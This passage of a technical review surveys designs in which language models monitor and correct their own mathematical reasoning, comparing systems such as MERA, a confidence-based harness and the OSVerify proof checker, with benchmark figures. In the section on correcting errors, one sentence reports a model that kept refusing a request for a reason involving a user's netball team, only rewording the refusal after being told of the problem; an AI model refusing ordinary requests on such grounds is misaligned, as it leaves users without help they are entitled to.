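Over five mathematics benchmarks, the method raised the score of a model with 7 billion parameters from 71.2% to 76.0% and cut its average output from 7,488 tokens to 4,680. Imitation alone gave 73.2% and 5,580 tokens. Adding a standard form of reinforcement learning to imitation raised the score to 74.7% but lengthened the output to 6,078 tokens. This is decent evidence for training control separately, but the full method also uses a different reward from the standard one, so the mask may not account for all of the gain.

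Ha and colleagues also compared MERA with a version in which a separate model writes the control passages during the run. The two-model version took 763 seconds per question on MATH-500, against 171 for MERA, and its accuracy was 3.1 points lower. Apparently only the single model had the extra training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of using two models. Still, it shows that moving a role into a separate model can make a system much slower and doesn't automatically improve supervision.

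MERA probably makes turning points easier to find, because a reader has fewer control sentences to look through and each one is more detailed. On problems from AIME 2024, a hard school competition, the average number of control sentences per solution fell from 44 to 17, and their average length rose from 15 tokens to 37.

Errors are harder to assign to a role. When the model stops at a wrong answer, its judgement and its decision are in the same passage rather than in separate fields. And since one model writes everything, the next reasoning passage can depart from the control passage before it. Ha and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem among their system's limitations, writing that the stated reasons for stopping, continuing or backtracking should be more "fine-grained and auditable".

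### A critique after every step

MERA's training examples put control passages where the reasoner hesitated, so a mistake made without hesitation may get no comment. Xu, Lan and colleagues (2025), in *Stepwise Think-Critique*, instead trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters to follow each paragraph of reasoning with a brief critique and a score, 1 for correct or 0 for incorrect.

The model first learned the format from 5,056 solutions with critiques by GPT-5. Reinforcement learning followed, with rewards for a correct answer, for the right format and for an accurate final critique. The critique reward was 1 if the model gave a correct final answer a score of 1 or an incorrect one a score of 0, and it was 0 otherwise. Nobody had labelled the intermediate steps, so this stage trained the critiques of those steps only indirectly, through the verdict on the final answer.

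The critiques don't control anything, and no rule requires the model to go back after a 0. This is close to what Nelson and Narens called a "spylike" mechanism, which monitors without acting. Users who want shorter output can switch the critiques off with a different prompt. On AIME problems, the critiques add about 44% to the length of the reasoning. Average accuracy over five benchmarks was nearly the same with critiques (48.4%) as without (48.5%), which suggests that they explain little about how the model reached its answer.

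According to the original abstract, the method "produces more interpretable reasoning traces". Xu and colleagues dropped that phrase from the abstract of a later version but kept the claim in the conclusion. They support it with examples and a measure of how often the scores are right, but report no test with readers. For the measure, they compared the model's scores with GPT-5-mini's labels for the steps of 1,200 solutions. On average, the model accepted 85.1% of the correct steps and flagged 57.3% of the incorrect ones. The harmonic mean of the two rates, which is low if either rate is low, averaged 67.4%. This was slightly above the 65.9% of the best of seven separate checking models, even though each of those had its threshold tuned to the test data.

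That is a good result for such a small model, but the combined figure doesn't show how many false flags a reader would have to check. The published counts imply that an average solution had about 180 steps, of which the model flagged about 45. Only half of those flags marked real errors, according to GPT-5-mini's labels. Xu and colleagues repeated the labelling on the AIME problems with Claude Opus 4.7, a stronger model, which found about half as many errors as GPT-5-mini. Its labels imply that only about a quarter of the flags on those problems were right, so someone who followed them would spend most of the time on steps with nothing wrong.

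The verdicts on final answers have the opposite weakness. The model accepted 89.8% of the correct answers but flagged only 42.6% of the wrong ones. Xu and colleagues warn that a positive critique does not guarantee correctness.

Two of their examples show how much the critiques vary in quality. In one, a player picks four numbers from ten, and the task is to find the chance that all four match the draw, given that at least two do. The model briefly proposes 1/15, and the critique correctly rejects it, but the model had already written "Wait, no" in the same step, so the critique added little to the reasoning text. In the other, the model converts an astronomical distance of 3 megaparsecs into 3,000 parsecs instead of 3 million. The critique confirms the conversion and gives it a score of 1.

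### A numerical rule as the controller

In all the designs so far, a language model writes the monitor's judgement in words, and usually a language model also decides what to do about it. In *LLMs Know When They Know, but Do Not Act on It*, Cao, Qin and colleagues (2026) instead used numbers for the judgement and a fitted rule for the decision. They call the system a metacognitive harness. A harness is the software around a model that determines what the model sees and when it runs.

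The work started from the observation that nine language models had, in Nelson and Narens's terms, monitoring without control. When asked how likely they were to be right, the models gave ratings that mostly tracked their accuracy, but they did not reliably reason for longer when their confidence was low.

The harness prompts the model for two ratings between 0 and 1. Before solving, the model reports a "feeling of knowing", which is its confidence that it knows the answer. The prompt forbids any calculation at this stage. After each attempt, the model reports a "judgment of learning", which here means its confidence in the answer it just gave. Both names come from research on human memory. The model also writes a short reason for each score, such as that it checked the result in two ways or that one case seemed tricky.

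A raw score of 0.8 can mean different things from different models, so Cao and colleagues fitted a separate rule for each one. Each model attempted 100 problems that don't appear in the main tests. The researchers plotted the score before solving each problem against the score afterwards, and marked whether the answer was right. A support vector machine, a type of classifier, then draws a boundary between the regions where answers tend to be right and wrong. A point's position relative to this boundary is converted into a probability that the answer is correct. The system stops if the probability is high enough. Otherwise, the model tries again.

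A retry includes the earlier answers, their confidence scores and the stated reasons for doubt, but not the earlier reasoning. It also includes an instruction to try a different method. Cao and colleagues left out the reasoning because a model that sees a complete failed solution tends to repeat its mistake. They included the doubts to direct the new attempt, since a model that sees nothing from the earlier attempts is only drawing another independent sample.

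If there is more than one attempt, another call to the model acts as a judge. It reads the attempts in random order, with their reasoning but without the confidence scores, and must choose one by number. The system then copies that answer exactly, so the judge cannot invent an answer that none of the attempts contains. Cao and colleagues found that the judge often did this when it could write freely.

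They tested the harness with Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 1,859 questions in science, programming and visual reasoning:

| Method | Accuracy (%) | Attempts per question | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single attempt | 48.3 | 1.0 | $0.29 |
| Self-Refine | 52.4 | 1.5 | $0.45 |
| Aggregation of four attempts | 53.7 | 4.0 | $1.42 |
| Metacognitive harness | 56.9 | 2.4 | $0.78 |

The harness was more accurate than aggregation, in which a model reads all four attempts and then gives a final answer, and it cost little more than half as much. The harness was also more accurate than Self-Refine, but each percentage point it gained over a single attempt cost nearly 6 cents per question, compared with about 4 cents for Self-Refine. Self-Refine therefore made better use of a small budget.

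### Why confidence helps with retries but not with selection

The harness helped most on questions where the model gave its first attempt a low score, raising accuracy from 16% to 42%. On questions with high initial confidence, accuracy fell slightly, from 67% to 64%. About a third of the high-confidence answers were wrong, and the system had little basis for flagging them, which limits the usefulness of confidence as a monitor.

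Cao and colleagues found that confidence varied much more between questions (standard deviation 0.270) than between attempts at the same question (median standard deviation 0.048). If a model rates three attempts at a hard question 0.35, 0.38 and 0.33, and an attempt at an easy one 0.90, the large gap between the questions is a good reason to spend more effort on the hard one. The small differences among the three attempts are probably noise, so choosing the one rated 0.38 is hardly better than choosing at random.

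A separate test on 100 questions fits this explanation. At least one of four attempts was right on 53% of the questions, but choosing the attempt with the highest confidence gave 44% accuracy, the same as making a single attempt.

The same test gives only weak support for the other parts of the design. The full harness scored 47%, against 45% when retries included no information about earlier attempts and 40% when they included the full earlier reasoning. Retrying at random, with the same average number of attempts, scored 45.7%. With 100 questions, the 95% confidence interval for the full harness runs from 37% to 57%, so any of these differences could be due to chance. The evidence that the rule stops at the right time is better. When it stopped after one attempt, the answer was right 76.7% of the time, compared with 42.6% for random stopping.

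The harness may also be hard to transfer to other models. Only one of the nine models, Sonnet 4.6, passed all of Cao and colleagues' checks on the quality of its ratings. Gemini 3 Flash, for example, tended to rate its right answers above its wrong ones, but its stated confidence differed from its success rate by about 50 percentage points on average.

An outsider can check a numerical controller more easily than a written one, because the two scores and the fitted boundary are enough to recompute the decision and see exactly why the system retried. MC²'s controller writes a justification for its action, but the justification may not be what produced the action. The weak part of the harness's record is the score, because a value such as 0.35 doesn't show where an error is. The reason given with the score might, but the retry rule never uses it.

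### Author and referee in research mathematics

In research mathematics, a problem may have no known answer, and a proof is worth little unless people can check it. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) describes several systems that Liu and his collaborators built for this work. The simplest, Rethlas, is a loop with a generator and a verifier.

The generator writes what Liu calls a blueprint. It resembles a mathematics paper, with a series of lemmas and their proofs, and ends with the main theorem in its original wording. The verifier acts as a referee and returns a summary, lists of critical errors and gaps, and hints for repair. The loop continues until the verifier reports no critical errors or gaps.

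The generator keeps its context between rounds, so it can build on partial results and remember dead ends. The verifier starts each round with a fresh context and sees only the blueprint and its references. Liu's reason is that authors believe their own proofs, "and so do models". In the metacognitive harness, by contrast, the model rates its answer in the same call that produces it.

The acceptance rule also makes some failures easier to trace to a role. Unlike MC², Rethlas has no controller that can overrule a negative report, so if an accepted proof contains an error, the verifier either missed it or failed to recognise it as an error.

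One of Liu's cases shows this happening. It asks whether two cocharacters (maps from the multiplicative group into another algebraic group) that become conjugate over a larger field must already be conjugate over the smaller one. GPT-5.5 Pro produced a wrong proof of the general case. Rethlas, using GPT-5.5, proved in 44 minutes that the answer is yes.

The proof had one small mistake. It needed a theorem from a copyrighted book, and Rethlas requires the generator to quote every outside result in full. To avoid reproducing the book's text, the generator searched the web, found a survey on the same subject, and cited a theorem from that instead. But the survey's version lacks the part the proof needed. Under the acceptance rule, the verifier must have accepted the citation.

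A mathematician could find this error by looking up the survey, because the blueprint states which result it uses and where. To learn why the generator chose the wrong source, they would need the record of the run, including the web search. Rethlas also saves its verification reports and its notes on toy examples, counterexamples and failed approaches, which a mathematician can read alongside the final proof.

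Danus, a larger system from the same group, enforces the separation more strictly. A main agent plans and assigns the work, several workers write proofs, and a verifier judges each claim. The main agent can't add a result to the shared collection, and only the verifier can declare one true. Liu stresses that the system enforces these limits through the tools it gives each agent rather than through written instructions. MC² relies on instructions, which its controller did not fully follow in the geometry example.

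Danus stores accepted results in a graph that records which ones depend on which. If someone finds an error, the system can remove the faulty result and everything that depends on it. But the graph soon becomes too large to read. One run, on a problem about matroids, which generalise linear independence, took about five days and produced 3,157 accepted results. The main theorem depends on 499 of them. Liu admits that the papers Danus writes are hard to read quickly, because they compress steps too much and use unconventional notation. He and his collaborators have since built OSVerify, a stricter verifier, partly because Danus sometimes accepted false results.

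Google DeepMind's Aletheia, from February 2026, also generates, verifies and revises proofs in ordinary mathematical language. According to Liu, it wrote a paper on eigenweights, a topic in arithmetic geometry, without human intervention. A mathematician can check that paper line by line. But a finished paper doesn't normally include the rejected drafts or the referee's objections, so a reader can't tell what the verifier caught or which revisions mattered.

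### The designs side by side

| System | What the monitor reads | What it emits | Who decides | What record remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-R1 | The latest five paragraphs and a restatement of the problem | OK or a warning, with advice | The supervisor decides whether to interrupt, the reasoner how to respond; a fixed budget can end the run | One text with labelled advice, plus the supervisor's verdicts if someone saves them |
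| MERA | The model's own text so far | An assessment and a suggestion, in prose | The same model | One text with labelled reasoning and control passages |
| Stepwise Think-Critique | The model's own text so far | A brief critique and a score of 0 or 1 after each step | No separate controller; the model simply continues | One text with a critique after each step |
| Metacognitive harness | The problem, then the model's own reasoning and answer | A confidence score before solving and after each attempt, with reasons | A fitted rule for retries; a separate judge for the final choice | Every attempt, the scores and reasons, and the judge's justification |
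| Rethlas | The written proof and its references | A summary, critical errors, gaps and repair hints | A fixed rule for acceptance; the generator for repairs | The proof, the referee's reports, and notes on failed approaches |
| Danus | One claimed result and its proof | A verdict on the claim | The main agent for plans; the verifier for what counts as true | A graph of accepted results, shared notes and a final paper |
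| Aletheia | A draft proof | Not specified in Liu's account | Not specified in Liu's account | Finished proofs and papers |

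## Does the monitor find real errors, and do corrections follow?

A monitor improves a system's answers only if it flags real errors and the next attempt corrects them. It can also make the answers worse. If the reasoner in the pens example had correctly calculated 28 dollars and the monitor had flagged an error anyway, the retry might have produced a wrong answer.

### The arithmetic of one round

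Suppose the controller orders a retry whenever the monitor reports an error. Five numbers then determine how much one round changes accuracy:

- p is the share of first attempts that are right.
- s is the share of wrong answers that the monitor flags.
- f is the false alarm rate, meaning the share of right answers that the monitor flags.
- r is the chance that a retry repairs a wrong answer after a flag.
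- q is the chance that a right answer survives the retry after a false alarm.

Repaired answers add (1 − p)sr to accuracy, and spoiled answers subtract pf(1 − q):

change in accuracy = (1 − p)sr − pf(1 − q)

The table applies this to 1,000 problems, with s = 0.6, f = 0.1, r = 0.4 and q = 0.8. The monitor and the retries are equally good in both columns, and only the reasoner differs.

| Per 1,000 problems | Reasoner starts at 70% | Reasoner starts at 95% |
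|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers flagged | 180 | 30 |
| Wrong answers repaired | 72 | 12 |
| Right answers flagged | 70 | 95 |
| Right answers spoiled | 14 | 19 |
| Net change in right answers | +58 | −7 |
| Share of flags that are true | 72% | 24% |
| Share of unflagged answers that are wrong | 16% | 2% |

Accuracy rises by 5.8 points for the weaker reasoner and falls by 0.7 points for the stronger one. It does not change when the starting accuracy is about 92%. A better reasoner makes fewer errors for the monitor to catch, while there are more right answers that its interventions could make wrong.

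This also changes how much a reader should trust the critiques. Nearly three in four flags are correct with the weaker reasoner, but only one in four is correct with the stronger one, even though the monitor is just as good as before. A report of no error is more reliable with the stronger reasoner.

In the second column, 12 traces replace a wrong answer with a right one and 19 replace a right answer with a wrong one. All 31 contain a reported error, a retry and a different answer, so that sequence doesn't show whether a correction was real.

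The formula simplifies by treating the five numbers as independent. The errors a strong reasoner still makes are probably harder to spot and repair, so s and r may fall as p rises. A controller that can overrule the monitor may avoid some of the damage. Further rounds won't necessarily help, because the remaining errors are the ones the monitor missed or the reasoner couldn't fix. This may partly explain why MC² did not keep improving as its limit on rounds rose.

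### Finding errors in advanced mathematics

Two papers from 2024 gave early reasons for doubt. Huang, Chen and colleagues, in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, found that models trying to correct their reasoning without outside feedback can fail to improve it. Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues, in *LLMs Cannot Find Reasoning Errors, but Can Correct Them Given the Error Location*, found that models often failed to locate errors they could correct when told where the errors were. The models were limited more by finding errors (s in the formula) than by correcting them (r).

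Measuring s requires knowing where the errors are. Establishing this took over 500 hours of human work for *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025), which collected 200 solutions by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 to 80 recent olympiad-level problems, most of which ask for a proof. Annotators, most of them with graduate training in mathematics, marked each of the 1,860 steps as correct or incorrect. A step that relied on an earlier mistake also counted as incorrect. By this strict standard, 42% of the steps were incorrect.

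Pandit and colleagues then had 29 models judge the same steps. Their main score averages the share of correct steps a model accepts and the share of incorrect steps it flags, so random guessing would score 50%. GPT-5 came first with 86.5%, ahead of Gemini 2.5 Pro with 83.4%. The published figures imply that Gemini flagged about 79% of the incorrect steps and wrongly flagged about 12% of the correct ones.

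Weaker models failed by accepting almost everything. Llama-3.3-70B accepted about 98% of the correct steps but flagged only about 10% of the incorrect ones, so a "no error found" entry from such a monitor would be almost no evidence that a step is correct. Even Seed-OSS-36B, a relatively strong open-weight model, sometimes accepted steps it should have rejected. For example, it approved a step that established an equality at a single point and then treated it as true everywhere, which the human annotators objected to.

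As in the formula, the share of flags that are correct depends on the share of steps that are incorrect. At the rates implied for Gemini, about 83% of its flags on this benchmark would be correct. If only 5% of the steps were incorrect, that would fall to about 26% at the same rates.

A reader also needs to know where an error begins, and this was harder for the models. When asked directly for the first incorrect step, GPT-5 scored 70.6% and Gemini 52.5%. Their scores rose to 76.7% and 66.1% when Pandit and colleagues had them judge every step and took the first one marked incorrect. The change didn't help every model, and it made some weaker ones worse on a measure that penalises lopsided results. Still, these gains suggest that a report form like MC²'s, with one field for the number of the faulty step, may keep a strong monitor from locating errors as accurately as it could.

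Pandit and colleagues also had GPT-5, Gemini and Claude each judge its own solutions, and found that on most problems the share of steps a model judged correctly was higher than the share it had written correctly. They see this as grounds for optimism, since a verifier may not need to be as strong as the model it checks. But a verifier that approved every step would make the two shares equal, so doing better than that requires only some ability to spot errors. The ranking of the 29 models is another reason for caution, because the better verifiers were roughly the better problem solvers.

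### Errors that the monitor may share

Most of the systems above use one model as both reasoner and monitor, so the monitor may miss the same errors the reasoner does. The *Hard2Verify* results don't settle whether this happens. Gemini caught a smaller share of the errors in its own solutions than in any other model's, but GPT-5 also did worst on Gemini's solutions, so those errors may have been harder to spot.

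A clearer case is an error that a model makes every time. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, had models answer short science and trivia questions 16 times each. They called an error self-consistent if all 16 answers were wrong and had the same meaning. Larger Qwen and Llama models made far fewer inconsistent errors than smaller ones, but about as many self-consistent errors.

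Tan and colleagues scored each detection method by the chance that it rates a random wrong answer as more suspect than a random right one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. For Llama-3.1-8B on the science questions, a method that looks for variation among the answers scored 0.88 on inconsistent errors but 0.46 on self-consistent ones. Their closest method to a monitor that shares the reasoner's model was asking the model whether its own answer was true. It scored 0.76 on inconsistent errors and 0.63 on self-consistent ones.

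When one model fills every role, the monitor might miss such an error and record no problem. If it did object, the retry would probably give the same answer. Majority voting would not help either, because the votes would be unanimous.

A different model may be able to catch errors that the first model repeats. When Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error, Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same one only 9.6% of the time. Tan and colleagues then trained a small classifier on a second model's internal activity as it processed the answer. Adding this signal to a similar classifier for the first model raised the detection score for Llama-3.1-8B from 0.73 to 0.83. These results come from older models and questions with short factual answers, so they don't show how much two models' mistakes overlap in long proofs. They do suggest that a monitor from another model family is worth the extra computation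 in some settings.

Experiments with planted errors can overstate how well models notice mistakes. Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, inserted false statements such as 3 + 4 = 6 into the reasoning of several models. On grade-school problems, three models from the DeepSeek-R1 family still gave the right final answer in 55% to 78% of cases while the reasoning stayed wrong, and they wrote out a correction in fewer than 6% of cases.

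The published shares imply that when these three models and a small Qwen3 model reasoned their way to a wrong conclusion without a planted error, the final answer was right only about 5% to 11% of the time. Comparing this with recovery from planted errors is a little unfair, because the planted errors were often in problems that the models could otherwise solve, while their own errors occurred on problems that they found hard. But a monitor is meant to catch the models' own errors, so its record on planted ones is a poor guide to how well it does that.

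### A monitor in two parts

Liu and his collaborators built OSVerify, a strict verifier that splits the monitor itself, after Danus accepted some false results. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (Nie, Ye and colleagues, 2026) starts from much the same observation as Tyen and colleagues, that searching a long proof for possible errors is hard but checking one specific objection may be easier.

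The first part, the proposer, tries to suggest at least one real error in every invalid solution. It looks for errors in the whole solution, then splits it into two parts and each of those into two more, checking every part. It always has the full text, because a passage can look wrong out of context.

The second part, the validator, receives the problem, the solution and one proposed error. It classifies the error as not real, minor or substantial. OSVerify repeats this judgement 16 times for each proposed error and records the share of "substantial" results. The solution's score is the highest share among its proposed errors, since one substantial error is enough to invalidate a proof. If the score reaches a threshold, OSVerify rejects the solution.

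Nie and colleagues set the threshold to limit how many valid solutions OSVerify rejects, and then measured how many invalid ones it rejects. In the terms of the formula, they fixed a ceiling on f and tried to raise s. They tested this on problems from the Putnam university competition, on Hard2Verify, and on FirstProof-Eval, which they built from research problems. The table shows the share of invalid solutions rejected when f was at most 5%, with the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in every role:

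| Invalid solutions rejected (%) | Putnam | Hard2Verify | FirstProof-Eval |
|---|---|---|---|
| One judgement of the whole solution | 0 | 54.4 | 0 |
| Vote of 16 such judgements | 38.4 | 69.2 | 35.9 |
| OSVerify | 70.4 | 84.7 | 58.0 |
| OSVerify with a specially trained validator | 89.6 | 83.2 | 62.3 |

The zeros mean that a single judgement rejected more valid solutions than the limit allowed, so the only permissible policy was to accept every solution.

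Extra computation doesn't explain OSVerify's advantage over voting. With about 128,000 tokens per solution on the Putnam problems, OSVerify rejected 86.2% of invalid solutions, while voting rejected 41.4%. The advantage was smaller with GPT-5-mini on Hard2Verify, where OSVerify reached 85.7% and voting reached 82.9%.

The figures are probably somewhat optimistic. For the main results, Nie and colleagues chose each threshold on the same solutions they used for testing, so the table shows the best each method could have done. The three sets also contained few valid solutions (50, 37 and 35, according to Liu), so a limit of 5% allowed only one or two wrongful rejections.

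By the published estimate, OSVerify also uses about 187,000 tokens per solution on Hard2Verify, more than 100 times what MC² used for a whole run on its easier problems.

The usefulness of such a monitor depends on how often the reasoner is right. Suppose the monitor rejects 58% of invalid solutions and 5% of valid ones. If only one solution in ten is valid, as might happen with open research problems, about 99% of its rejections are justified. A mathematician would need to read about five of the solutions the monitor lets through to find a valid one, compared with about seven using the voting method. But if 95% of solutions are valid, only 38% of the monitor's rejections are justified.

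Beyond accuracy, splitting the proposer from the validator makes failures easier to trace. When OSVerify accepts an invalid proof, a saved record of the proposals can show whether the proposer never suggested the error or the validator dismissed it. Nie and colleagues made such a diagnosis on Hard2Verify, where training the validator brought no improvement. They explain that the untrained validator had already reached the limit set by the proposer's coverage, so further improvement required proposing more of the real errors. Separating the monitor from the controller has the same advantage one level up, because it helps show which part is at fault.

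### Mistakes that other reviewers missed

Nie and colleagues also ran OSVerify with frontier models on recent research. It found a non-trivial mistake in each of 11 mathematics preprints from OpenAI. Human experts confirmed the mistakes, which OpenAI's own models had missed. The papers' main conclusions still held after revision.

In another case, OSVerify found an error in an early draft of a proof of the Manin constant conjecture, a number theory problem that had been open for more than 50 years. Twelve rounds of AI review missed the error. Some of those rounds used Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, while OSVerify ran on an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The error affected three passages, and OSVerify proposed corrections to them.

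Liu describes a third case that is more informative about correction. GPT-6 Pro drafted a proof that two ways of constructing a basis in representation theory agree, and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, reviewed it. OSVerify then found a major error. After GPT-6 Pro revised the proof, ChatGPT and Codex reviewed it three more times without objecting. A trace that ended there would have made the correction look complete, but OSVerify found a second error, which invalidated the revised proof.

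These cases are good evidence that OSVerify can find serious errors that strong models miss. They are weaker evidence about how often it does so, because its developers selected the cases and did not report how many false alarms the experts had to dismiss. Liu co-wrote both the OSVerify paper and the paper on the Manin constant, so his account isn't independent.

### Doubting an answer and withdrawing it

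A monitor that finds a real error doesn't improve the answer if the system keeps it anyway. The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery, published in April 2026, tests a simple form of the link between detecting an error and acting on it. Cacioli gave 20 models 524 items covering learning, calibration, social reasoning, attention, executive function and decisions about when to ask for help. In one item, the model had to say whether 0.000999 or 0.00100 is larger. After each answer, the model chose whether to keep or withdraw it, and whether to bet that it was right.

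The main measure is the share of wrong answers a model withdraws minus the share of right answers it withdraws. If a withdrawal counts as a flag, this is s − f. A model that withdraws answers at random scores about zero.

Cacioli describes three profiles. Five models, four of them versions of Gemini, kept at least 95% of their answers whether or not they were right. DeepSeek R1 withdrew 91% to 99% of its answers, although nearly all of them were correct. Eight models were selective, with average differences of at least 15 points. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the largest, at 39.4 points. The remaining models didn't consistently fit any profile.

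Cacioli reads the first profile as consistent with what Nelson and Narens would call monitoring without control. But a model might also keep everything because it can't reliably detect its errors. The test records only the decisions, so it can't distinguish a monitor that reports no errors from a controller that doesn't act on accurate reports. A trace with separate entries for the report and the decision could distinguish them, at least for what the model writes down.

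The highest scores also need careful interpretation. Sonnet's largest difference, 93 points, came from the 88 items on executive function, of which it answered 86 (97.7%) correctly. The figures fit only if it withdrew both wrong answers and six of the right ones. That is excellent monitoring by the standard of s − f, but six of the eight withdrawals were mistaken, the same pattern as in the second column of the table at the start of this section. Sonnet's average difference over the other four tasks was about 26 points.

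Accuracy and monitoring were nearly unrelated, with a correlation of 0.16, although the paper describes their rankings as "largely inverted". Moving the profile thresholds by five points would reclassify about half the models, and each model saw each item only once. The safest conclusion seems to be that high accuracy doesn't guarantee good monitoring, which matters because developers often choose models by accuracy.

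Withdrawing an answer is also easier than repairing it. The battery therefore has nothing to say about r.

### When criticism does harm

The formula predicts that indiscriminate criticism will damage good answers. Hou, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested a similar prediction in *Knowing When to Critique*, while developing MetaCrit. Their system runs four components on every question: a generator, a monitor that may comment on the answer but not change it, a control agent that criticises the reasoning, and a synthesiser that writes the final response.

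For comparison, Hou and colleagues added the sentence "Distinguish trick questions if needed" to the answering prompt of eight other methods and ran them with GPT-3.5-Turbo on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. All eight got worse. Self-Refine fell from 75.9% to 18.2%, and a method that combines the answers of several simulated experts fell from 89.4% to 27.7%. MetaCrit scored 94.1%.

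Hou and colleagues conclude that criticism should come from a separate agent that reads a completed answer. The drops show that a general instruction to be suspicious can ruin good answers. They are weaker evidence for using a separate agent, because MetaCrit also differs from the altered methods in making four calls to the model and having a synthesiser that can discard bad objections.

Removing one role at a time gives a more direct test. MetaCrit's score on TruthfulQA fell to 75.3% without the monitor and to 76.6% without the control agent. On 50 problems with misleading premises, it fell from 84% to 48% without the monitor and to 42% without the control agent. Both roles seem to matter on questions designed to mislead. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, removing either role lowered the score by less than two points. These tests don't compare the two roles with a single critic that replaces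 both, and that comparison was also missing for MC².

The paper also recommends switching off the control agent when the right answer is already clear, on the grounds that accuracy on CrowS-Pairs, a test about stereotypes, improved without it. But the paper's table shows that accuracy fell from 82.1% with the full system to 79.1% without the agent. The recommendation may still be sensible, but this result doesn't support it.

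Criticism can help even when a model's starting accuracy is high. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 94.3% on TruthfulQA alone and 98.8% with MetaCrit, but the method with simulated experts lowered its score to 85.2%. The example monitor at the start of this section would have slightly reduced accuracy from 94.3%, so MetaCrit must have spoiled fewer right answers than that monitor would, repaired more wrong ones, or both.

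### What happens after a correct critique

To study r alone, researchers need critiques that are nearly always right. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Friction*, produced them by giving a feedback model the correct answer and, where available, a full solution. This model explained what was wrong without revealing the final answer. The solver then tried again for up to ten rounds, with all its earlier answers and the feedback in view. It retried only wrong answers, so there were no false alarms.

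The solvers were Llama models and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with and without extended thinking. Their accuracy usually rose quickly over the first two to four rounds and then levelled off. Jiang and colleagues compared it with the accuracy each model would have reached by using all the feedback, after allowing for faulty feedback. On AIME 2024, a school competition, even the best models stayed 15% to 25% below that level after ten rounds. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the gap was 3% to 8%.

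Another model, o4-mini, then classified the problems that Claude had still not solved. Depending on the test, it attributed 63% to 100% of them to the solver's failure to use clear and accurate feedback. Human annotators agreed with 96% of its labels in a sample. Most of the other failures came from poor feedback, which a critic can give even when it knows the answer.

In the three-role system, the monitor may correctly report an error and the controller may sensibly decide to retry, but the reasoner may still give another wrong answer. Role labels help here because a reader who can tell that the criticism is right can attribute the failure to the reasoner. The final answer alone would not show that the system had found the problem.

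The content of the feedback mattered. Llama-4-Maverick solved 22 of the 30 AIME problems with detailed feedback and 14 when told only that its answer was wrong. This is encouraging for written critiques, though it doesn't show which critique caused which change of answer.

Jiang and colleagues could not find what caused the resistance. Models that were more confident in their first answers weren't more resistant, and neither were models working on familiar subjects. Different models got stuck on different questions. On multiple-choice questions, solvers often returned to the same one or two wrong choices, even though they could have eliminated the options one by one.

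More recent work has found similar behaviour. *Seq@K* (2026) reports that some revised programs were identical to the failed attempt, more often with DeepSeek and Qwen models. Other revisions changed the wording but left the fault in place. One model refused a request for a reason that involved the user's netball team. When told of the problem, it reworded the refusal but kept the reason.

Models may fail to correct errors partly because they can see the failed attempt. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) studied six small models that call software tools. After a failed call and its error message appeared in the transcript, all six became more likely to write that call again. On 19% of items, the model's most likely output reproduced the failed call exactly, compared with 0% before the failure. The call's text was the main cause, and the error message made little difference. The effect may be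 weaker in large models working on proofs than in these small models making short tool calls.

A controller can counteract this by restricting what the reasoner sees or returns. Jiang and colleagues sampled 25 new answers in each round and discarded any that repeated an earlier wrong one, which improved accuracy but did not close the gap. The metacognitive harness leaves earlier reasoning out of its retries for the same reason. A system can still save every failed attempt for a human reader, but giving the reasoner the same record may make it repeat its mistakes.

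## What can automatic checks find in a structured trace?

The monitors in the previous section were mostly language models, which can miss errors or report false ones. An ordinary program applies the same test every time, but it can only check a record whose parts it can recognise, which labels make possible. The experiments below test labelled reasoning in general. None of them compares a system that has a separate reasoner, monitor and controller with one that doesn't, so they are relevant to that design only because its traces are also labelled.

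### Reasoning in the form of a program log

*Watch Your Steps* (Cohen and Cohen, 2024) introduced Program Trace Prompting, which rewrites the worked examples in a prompt to look like the log of a running program. Each step has a function name, inputs and an output. The model then writes the same kind of log for a new problem.

One of their tasks is to decide whether a sentence about sport is plausible, such as one in which the footballer Santi Cazorla scores a touchdown. One step takes "Santi Cazorla" and returns "soccer". Another takes "scored a touchdown" and returns "NFL football and rugby". The last step takes both results and returns "False" because they don't match. Each step is a function without code. A language model can fill in the output, whereas a program that returns the right sport for any phrase would be hard to write.

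On 23 varied reasoning tasks, a Claude Sonnet model from 2024 scored 86.4% with this format and 85.5% with an ordinary chain of thought. More than 99% of the steps were well formed, so a program could separate them. The format lowered the scores of weaker models, and several small open ones lost between 9 and 13 points on a subset of the tasks.

Leng, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Semi-structured LLM Reasoners Can Be Rigorously Audited*, avoided this loss by training the format into a model with 7 billion parameters. They first trained it to imitate logs written by Claude, then used reinforcement learning to reward correct answers and correct formatting. They call the result a semi-structured reasoning model. A program can read the frame of each step but can't run the step, and the contents can be any text. Over ten benchmarks, the model averaged 59.9%, against 59.1% for a model with similar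 training on ordinary chains of thought, so the labels didn't reduce accuracy, at least at this size.

### Counting the rules

The main tests were medical calculations based on patients' notes. Some apply a formula, and others add up points under a list of rules. The prompt includes the formula or the rules, so a program can check whether the model followed them.

Take a simplified score that gives one point each for a temperature above 38 °C, a heart rate above 90 and a breathing rate above 20. The patient's values are 38.5, 80 and 24, so the score should be 2. A model might write this log:

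| Step | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Analyse input | The question and the note | Three rules: temperature, heart rate, breathing rate |
| Get data | Temperature | 38.5 |
| Evaluate rule | Is 38.5 above 38? | 1 point |
| Get data | Breathing rate | 24 |
| Evaluate rule | Is 24 above 20? | 1 point |
| Add up points | 1, 1 | 2 |

Leng and colleagues use "audit" to mean a short test that a program runs on such a log. One of their audits compares the number of rules extracted in the first step with the number of "evaluate rule" steps that follow. Here, there are three rules but only two evaluation steps, so the trace fails. The test uses neither medical knowledge nor the patient's note.

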